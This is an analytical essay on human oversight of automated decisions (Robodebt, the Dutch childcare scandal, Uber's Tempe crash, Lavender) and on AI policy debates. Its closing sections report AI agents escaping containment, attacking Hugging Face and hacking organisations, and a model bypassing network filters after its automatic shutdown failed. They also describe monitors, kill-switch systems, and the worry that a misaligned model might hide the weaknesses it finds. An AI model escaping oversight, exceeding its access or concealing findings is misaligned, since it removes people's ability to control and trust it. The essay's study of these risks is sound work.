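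Robodebt removed a human check that had worked tolerably well. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, described the change in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Officers had previously used the tax data only to select about 20,000 files a year. They read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records. The government's expected savings from Robodebt depended on cutting out this work. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week and left the compliance team's telephone number off them so that people would have to respond online. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts in the online phase.

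So nobody was in the loop for most individual debts. But many people worked on or around the scheme, and several of them saw what was wrong:

- Late 2014: Government lawyers warned that averaging might conflict with the law.
- February 2015: Officials told ministers that the law would need to change. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards did not mention averaging and said no new law was necessary.
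- 2017: The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked about the scheme's legality. Officials gave him new internal advice in its favour, and he left the question out of his report. Ministers then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.
- From 2017: Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income.
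- August 2018: Outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had it finalised nor acted on it.

It took people four years to stop Robodebt. The scheme ended only after two people took their debts to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General, one of the government's chief legal advisers, concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. Tribunal members noticed the error and refused to enforce it, as the safeguard argument expects people to do. But each refusal protected just one person, because the tribunal could rule only on individual debts. It did not publish these decisions, so others with the same problem could not easily learn about them.

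The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind its automated decisions for experts to examine, and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. An auditor could have challenged the income averaging method itself, which no appeal did until the cases reached the Federal Court.

Robodebt was a failure of institutions. Better software would not have corrected it, because the people in charge had reasons not to look closely. The system applied fixed rules, and its central error came from a simple division, so none of this is evidence about the power of AI.

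### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials did review individual cases. The Dutch tax authorities pay part of families' childcare costs in advance, up to 96 percent for those on low incomes. In 2013 they began using a computer model to look for incorrect applications and possible fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how it worked:

1. The model gave each application points for several dozen risk factors. Not being a Dutch citizen was one of them.
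2. The system approved applications with low scores automatically.
3. It sent those with the highest scores to an official, and the family's payments stopped at once.
4. The official reviewed the application and could label the family as fraudsters.

The official had the authority to clear a family but did not know why the model had selected it. The tax authorities were also under pressure to find fraud, because they had to recover enough money to pay for their new detection methods. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for them to reclaim everything a family had received, often tens of thousands of euros. If someone they had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, they assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let the person pay in instalments. Many families fell into debt, and some lost their homes.

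The model could learn from past cases, so it was closer to AI than Robodebt was, but it was still a simple scoring system. Amnesty International does not attribute all the harm to the model, since much of it came from harsh rules. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After an alert concerning 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

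Independent reviewers add little if they all apply the same unjust rule. Dutch families could appeal to a court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that parents who had not paid a small part of their own share of childcare costs could lose the entire benefit. Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reported that a parliamentary committee found ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A later inquiry concluded that the judiciary had offered no protection, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

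### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system does harm, the person closest to it often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the cases she describes, an operator with little control over a system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

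A death in Tempe, Arizona, is a well-known but imperfect example. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, and the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a show on her phone. Uber's own system could not brake automatically in such an emergency and relied on her to do so, as AZPM's *Safety agency says distracted driver caused fatal Uber autonomous test vehicle crash* explains.

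The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Vasquez began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency only as contributing factors. Visual Expert, a site that comments on such cases, objects that this wording puts the blame on Vasquez. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

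Vasquez had more control than the idea of a crumple zone implies. An alert operator would have had two to four seconds to see and avoid Herzberg, according to SouthGATV's *Feds blame distracted test driver in Uber self-driving car death*. Uber also bore some of the consequences. It suspended its tests, settled with members of Herzberg's family and eventually gave up its self-driving unit. But Uber had made a person's attention the last protection against its software's mistakes, although people are known to be bad at watching for rare events. It had also cut the crew of each car from two to one a few months earlier. A company has less reason to correct a design like this if it can expect the operator to take most of the blame.

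### Twenty seconds for a target

The most serious reports of hasty approval come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described an AI system called Lavender, which rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had approved its use after a check of several hundred cases found it was right about 90 percent of the time.

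One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officer felt like nothing more than a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it would not have been militants. Checking that a target was male would catch few of these errors. The officers said the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, or men with the same name as a militant, all of whom would have passed the check.

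The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The officers' accounts are serious testimony but not an official finding, because the officers are anonymous and outsiders cannot inspect the army's records. Both sides agree that a person approved every target. This matters for the rules on autonomous weapons that governments have begun to discuss, because a treaty that required only human approval would permit the 20-second check as well as the careful one.

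### Oversight as an excuse

Token human review can be worse than none if it helps a flawed system get adopted. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued this in a 2022 paper on 41 policies that call for human oversight of such systems. He found little evidence that people can do what these policies require. Suppose an agency wants to buy an unreliable tool for deciding who gets benefits, and critics object. The agency answers them by promising that an official will review every result, then buys the tool. Green calls this "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms". Without the promise, the agency might have had to improve the tool or give it up. If the tool later harms someone, the agency can blame the official.

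Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives could then reject the proposal. Nevada's benefits agency, for instance, would have to test its referees' reviews before the tool affected anyone's income.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the criticism to companies and commentators. It compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company makes its products sound better for the environment than they are. The phrase comes from engineering, where the loop was an actual circuit. A robot's sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions to the motors, and a person can watch and adjust the circuit. A system that decides on a loan has no such circuit, because the decision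 does not normally go back to where the information came from. In everyday speech, being "kept in the loop" only means being told things. A company can therefore use the phrase to suggest that an employee has control when the employee merely receives information.

Wilson and colleagues point out that the law gives organisations a further reason to exaggerate the human's role, because some of the GDPR's protections apply only to fully automated decisions. A token reviewer should not count as human involvement, but an applicant refused a loan can rarely find out how carefully anyone looked at the file.

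*Humanwashing* does not measure how common misleading claims are. Its objection to the metaphor is the weaker part of its argument, because "in the loop" can be useful if a company states who must approve what. Wilson and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that people who hear the phrase should always ask what effect the person has on the decisions and whether anyone has tested it.

Neither criticism shows that agencies should drop human review. Robodebt harmed people after the government removed the officers who used to check each file. Those officers caught errors, and because they worked slowly, the department could not issue 20,000 dubious demands in a week.

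### When review works

A reviewer with time, evidence and authority can prevent much harm, and the Dutch government's attempt to compensate the families it had wronged is a well-documented case. Its compensation office gave applicants a quick first check. They could then have a full assessment, in which a personal case handler helped them tell their story and the office reviewed the records year by year to see what had happened.

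By the end of 2025, the office had recognised 43,753 of 69,577 applicants as victims, according to the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The quick check had failed to recognise about 14,740 of these victims, or about a third. Without the full assessment, they would have missed out on at least €442 million in total, since each was entitled to at least €30,000. The ministry attributes the difference to the extra time and information in the full assessment, and to parents having more room to explain themselves.

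The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the quick check was provisional and the office had instructions to be generous, whereas the officials who had first accused these families were under pressure to recover money. Careful review was also slow. The office took until the end of 2025, almost five years after the cabinet resigned, to finish nearly all the full assessments. By then, 5,286 applicants turned down after the quick check had given up their right to a full assessment, so any mistakes in their cases may remain. The full assessments were not always right. When the office ruled on formal objections to its decisions, it upheld 21 percent completely and 16 percent in part.

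Even so, the case supports a version of step 3. People can catch a system's mistakes if their organisation gives them the means and wants them to succeed. That condition is hardest to meet when the organisation intends the harm.

### Surveillance with mediocre AI

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to decide which members of the mostly Muslim population to investigate. Human Rights Watch examined the platform's mobile app in 2019 and found that much of its logic was crude. For instance, using an unusual amount of electricity could make someone a suspect, and the app then prompted an officer to find out why. A leaked document published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists shows that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what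 they called education and training, and detained another 706 on criminal charges. China's government has dismissed such leaks as fabrications and describes the camps as vocational training centres.

This kind of control does not require accurate AI. Imagine a country of 10 million people, of whom 10,000 actively oppose the government. A mediocre system flags 80 percent of the opponents, but also 5 percent of everyone else:

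- opponents flagged: 0.80 × 10,000 = 8,000
- other people flagged: 0.05 × 9,990,000 = 499,500

More than 98 percent of the people the system flags have done nothing to oppose the government. A fair police force would discard it for that reason, but a government that rules by fear can still use it, because it flags most of the government's opponents and the false alarms make everyone else more careful.

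Mass surveillance with AI can be cheap. Suppose a basic language model can read a million words for 20 US cents. Reading 5,000 words of private messages a day from each of 16 million people, the population of East Germany, would cost about $16,000 a day. The model would misunderstand jokes and miss coded language, but the East German secret police made the same mistakes and cost far more.

Xinjiang's system still needed many people to install equipment, collect data, visit homes and guard the camps. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 police and other security jobs that the region advertised in the year from August 2016. Workers might have protected people by refusing to take part, but the government could pay, pressure or persuade enough people to do the work, and each handled only a small part of it.

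AI's limits rule out some dystopias. A system that cannot act for long without help cannot seize and keep power, and a ruler whose machines cannot replace soldiers and officials still has to worry about their loyalty. But as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, people can cause severe harm by misusing systems that have little autonomy. Wrongful debts on a national scale, careless killing in war and constant surveillance are possible with AI that needs people at every stage, if enough of those people cooperate or look away.

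## What happens if either view is acted on and proves wrong

Governments can't wait to see who is right about AI's limits, because laws and institutions take years to build. They have to prepare for something, and the other future may arrive:

| | AI keeps needing people | AI becomes superhuman at nearly all work |
|---|---|---|
| **Society prepares for lasting limits** | Offices test their human reviewers, many companies sell AI, and regulators deal with wrongful decisions, fraud and lost jobs. | Companies run systems that they cannot reliably contain. Offices have forgotten how to work without AI, and the law relies on reviewers who no longer catch its errors. |
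| **Society prepares for superhuman AI** | A few licensed companies control advanced AI. Officials monitor data centres for a danger that never comes, and hospitals wait longer for useful tools. | Inspectors and shutdown systems are already at work, and rival countries have agreed on limits. People have a chance of staying in charge. |

Dystopian outcomes are possible in every cell. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair belong in the top left, because their software needed people. In the top right, AI or its owners could take control before anyone had built a defence. In the bottom left, people pay for protection they did not need, and officials may keep emergency powers after the reason for them has gone. In the bottom right, the safeguards could still fail.

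Each view may also prove partly right. AI already outperforms people in parts of mathematics but fails at most paid freelance projects, so a society may need both kinds of preparation at once.

### Waiting until the limits have gone

People who expect AI to stay limited see no hurry to build safeguards that only a far more capable AI would require. This is dangerous because the safeguards have to work before that AI arrives. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its oversight duties for uses such as benefits decisions will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. If superhuman AI arrived at the start of 2035, a government that took as long to pass and apply a law would have to propose it by about May 2028, while AI still visibly needed people.

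The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, compares the risks of AI with other problems that people acted on too late. Some bacteria now resist almost all antibiotics, and we wish doctors had prescribed fewer of them decades ago. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the spread of the coronavirus and expected a pandemic. Others thought this relied on too many unproven assumptions, and that predictions of disaster seldom come true. When the evidence was strong enough to convince the second group, much of the time to prepare had passed.

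Safeguards that work well on today's AI can add to the complacency. The AI Futures Project accepts that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against much more capable AI. It compares the situation to that of the CIA, which no doubt has excellent computer security but still has to worry that some of its own employees are Russian spies.

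These examples favour early action partly because the fears turned out to be justified. The group itself mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Early safeguards may also be designed for the wrong technology. The AI Act's drafters started before ChatGPT existed, and Gardhouse and colleagues find the result ill-suited to AI agents. The complacency argument is therefore strongest for preparations that would be useful against many kinds of AI, such as training inspectors, and weaker for detailed rules about systems nobody has seen.

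### Restrictions that do harm themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the bottom-left cell. They use "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These policies appeal to people who expect superintelligence, because a government can watch five companies more easily than five thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that such policies would be hard to enforce and make society less safe.

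A limit on building capable AI is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost. If training costs halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $1 million in ten years. Inspectors who began with a few giant data centres would then have to watch a large number of ordinary businesses, and keeping the limit effective would take increasingly harsh measures.

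If the limit did hold, a few companies would supply nearly everyone, and a flaw in one model would affect every product built on it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single malicious program could spread around the world. Society would also have relied on keeping AI out of the wrong hands and neglected its other defences, so it would be vulnerable if a thief copied a restricted model or a hostile state trained its own. Only the licensed companies' researchers would have the access needed to study the models' dangers in depth.

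Narayanan and Kapoor add that the same way of thinking gives more power to AI. A developer that does not trust its users may leave safety decisions to the model and give it more private data to improve those decisions. For example, a chatbot might read someone's search history to judge whether a question about chemicals is innocent. Developers who do this build systems with more autonomy and access, which people who fear superintelligence want to avoid.

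Restrictions could help cause a dystopia. Davidson and his co-authors describe one route to a coup that starts with a few officials or executives keeping the best AI to themselves, and a strict licensing law could let them do this legally. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to restrictions on principle, because they think a democracy needs better grounds for curbing its citizens' liberty than a disputed view that a sensible person might not share.

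They would rather build resilience, the capacity of a society to take a shock and keep working. To prevent a biological attack, for example, they would restrict dangerous materials and equipment, which hinders an attacker whether the instructions came from AI or a website. They also want to protect the free press, report AI failures and help defenders find software weaknesses before attackers do.

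Most of these measures would help in any future, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some, such as releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Their plan is weak on open models, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

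The AI Futures Project replies that it does not want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects the companies to reach dangerous capabilities first, so it would restrict them, or have countries such as the United States and China agree to slow down together. Such rules could reduce the power of the largest companies. It also doubts that spreading a technology widely always makes a society more resilient. For example, a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more easily if it had to deal with a few large banks rather than thousands of cryptocurrencies.

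Narayanan and Kapoor's argument weakens the case for licences that let a few companies continue more than the case for a limit that binds everyone. But even a universal limit needs an enforcer, who gains the power to inspect and punish.

### How likely superhuman AI has to be

A simple calculation can bring the two worries together. Suppose superhuman AI would cause a loss of 100 units on average, and a precaution that costs 1 unit would cut that loss by a tenth. If p is the chance of superhuman AI, the precaution is worth its cost when

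p × 0.1 × 100 > 1

so p has to exceed 10 percent.

Now suppose the precaution also concentrates power, and that this costs society k units whether or not superhuman AI arrives. The precaution is then worthwhile only if

p > (1 + k) / 10

If licensing a few companies had a 4 percent chance of leading to a dictatorship, and the dictatorship would cost 50 units, k would be 2. The threshold rises quickly as that chance grows:

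| Chance that the precaution leads to a dictatorship | k | Chance of superhuman AI above which the precaution pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10% |
| 4% | 2 | 30% |
| 10% | 5 | 60% |
| 18% | 9 | it never pays |

Some precautions also prevent harm from the AI we already have, which makes k negative. If independent audits saved half a unit by catching another failure like Robodebt, the threshold would fall to 5 percent. If they saved more than 1 unit, they would be worthwhile even if superhuman AI never came.

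These numbers are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If the loss were 1,000 units instead of 100, the first threshold would drop from 10 percent to 1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations as a basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but an AI catastrophe has no comparable record or rules. Forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Nobody can be sure whether a given restriction would reduce or increase the danger.

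The AI Futures Project answers that nuclear war raises much the same problem. Two groups of skilled forecasters once gave estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war that differed by a factor of ten, yet few people conclude that governments should ignore the risk. This seems right, because a government that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. But if nobody can agree on p, it makes sense to begin with measures that are worth taking even if p is very low. For example, an audit that pays for itself can be supported both by people who think superhuman AI is almost certain and by people who think it is nearly impossible.

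### What both sides accept

In November 2025, authors from the two camps published a list of such measures. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, brought together Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree on the following:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and develop controls that work even if it is.
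- Current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers of the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test systems during training as well as at the end of it.
- The law should give more protection to whistleblowers and to outside researchers who study AI's dangers.
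- Governments should have enough technical experts to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Businesses and public services should generally adopt AI, partly so that defenders can use it against threats such as cyberattacks.
- Governments should look out for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

The two camps support some of these measures for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment will help manage AI's effects. *AI 2027* expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers alignment essential. It also says that handing important decisions to AI may one day make sense, once someone has rigorously shown that this is safe.

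Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if, within a decade, companies develop and deploy AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. AI has already advanced faster than either camp expected. The joint text predicts that in early 2029 AI will still be unable to discover new science independently, which is hard to reconcile with the proofs of 2026. Governments may therefore have less time than expected to adopt the listed policies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that even these relatively easy policies will be a huge challenge in practice, and that if they fail there is little hope for more radical ones.

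### Attempts to stop development

More radical demands predate the joint text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Its October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in." The signers include Hinton and Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama.

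A prohibition avoids one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections because it does not favour a few licensed companies. Their point about enforcement still applies, since a country that cheated could gain a great advantage. The text is also too short to settle where ordinary AI research ends and superintelligence begins, or who decides that scientists have reached a consensus. Those details would determine how much power the enforcers had.

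On November 12, 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. If the nonprofits won, the order would stop some of the strongest developers but not their rivals in China.

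Companies can also get into legal trouble for slowing down. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development until safeguards catch up helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law, so a joint slowdown may need a government's permission even when every company wants it.

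### What companies did to keep the power to intervene

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident involved compromised accounts across four services. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks and tightened its rules. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes automatic monitors designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the run.

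*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that neither company was stopping, and that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. However, TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's improvements did not last long. On September 20, a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand. The person who saw the alert may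 have assumed that the shutdown had worked, which would be a case of automation bias.

According to TechSpot, OpenAI announced on September 25 that it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. These decisions show that a leading company can stop when it is worried. But the pause lasted about four weeks at most, too short to show that OpenAI would accept a long delay, and OpenAI itself decided when to start again.

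According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training had resumed by October 23 after a security overhaul. It now runs without live internet access. OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to break out of isolated virtual computers, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were meant to be separate. It is better to discover these weaknesses in a test than after an escape, but people are relying on AI to find the weaknesses in barriers against AI, and a misaligned model might not report everything it found.

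OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its research models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours, but it doesn't include the time taken to decide. The system also stops the models if it breaks down itself, so a failed shutdown like the one in September should no longer leave a model running. While the system is working, the models keep running unless someone decides to stop them, so OpenAI's staff are still on the loop. The system also could not stop a copy that had reached computers outside OpenAI's control.

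Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators in to observe their work. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access much like its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering a set range of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

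Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's power, because bank examiners represent a government that can restrict or close a bank. METR can warn the public about a dangerous model but cannot stop it. Its evaluators are still a real improvement on the complete secrecy that both camps in the joint text fear.

These measures may have done little to reassure the companies' own staff. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating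 whether to keep future models for internal use only.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The September escape supports this last point, since it involved a research model that no customer could use.
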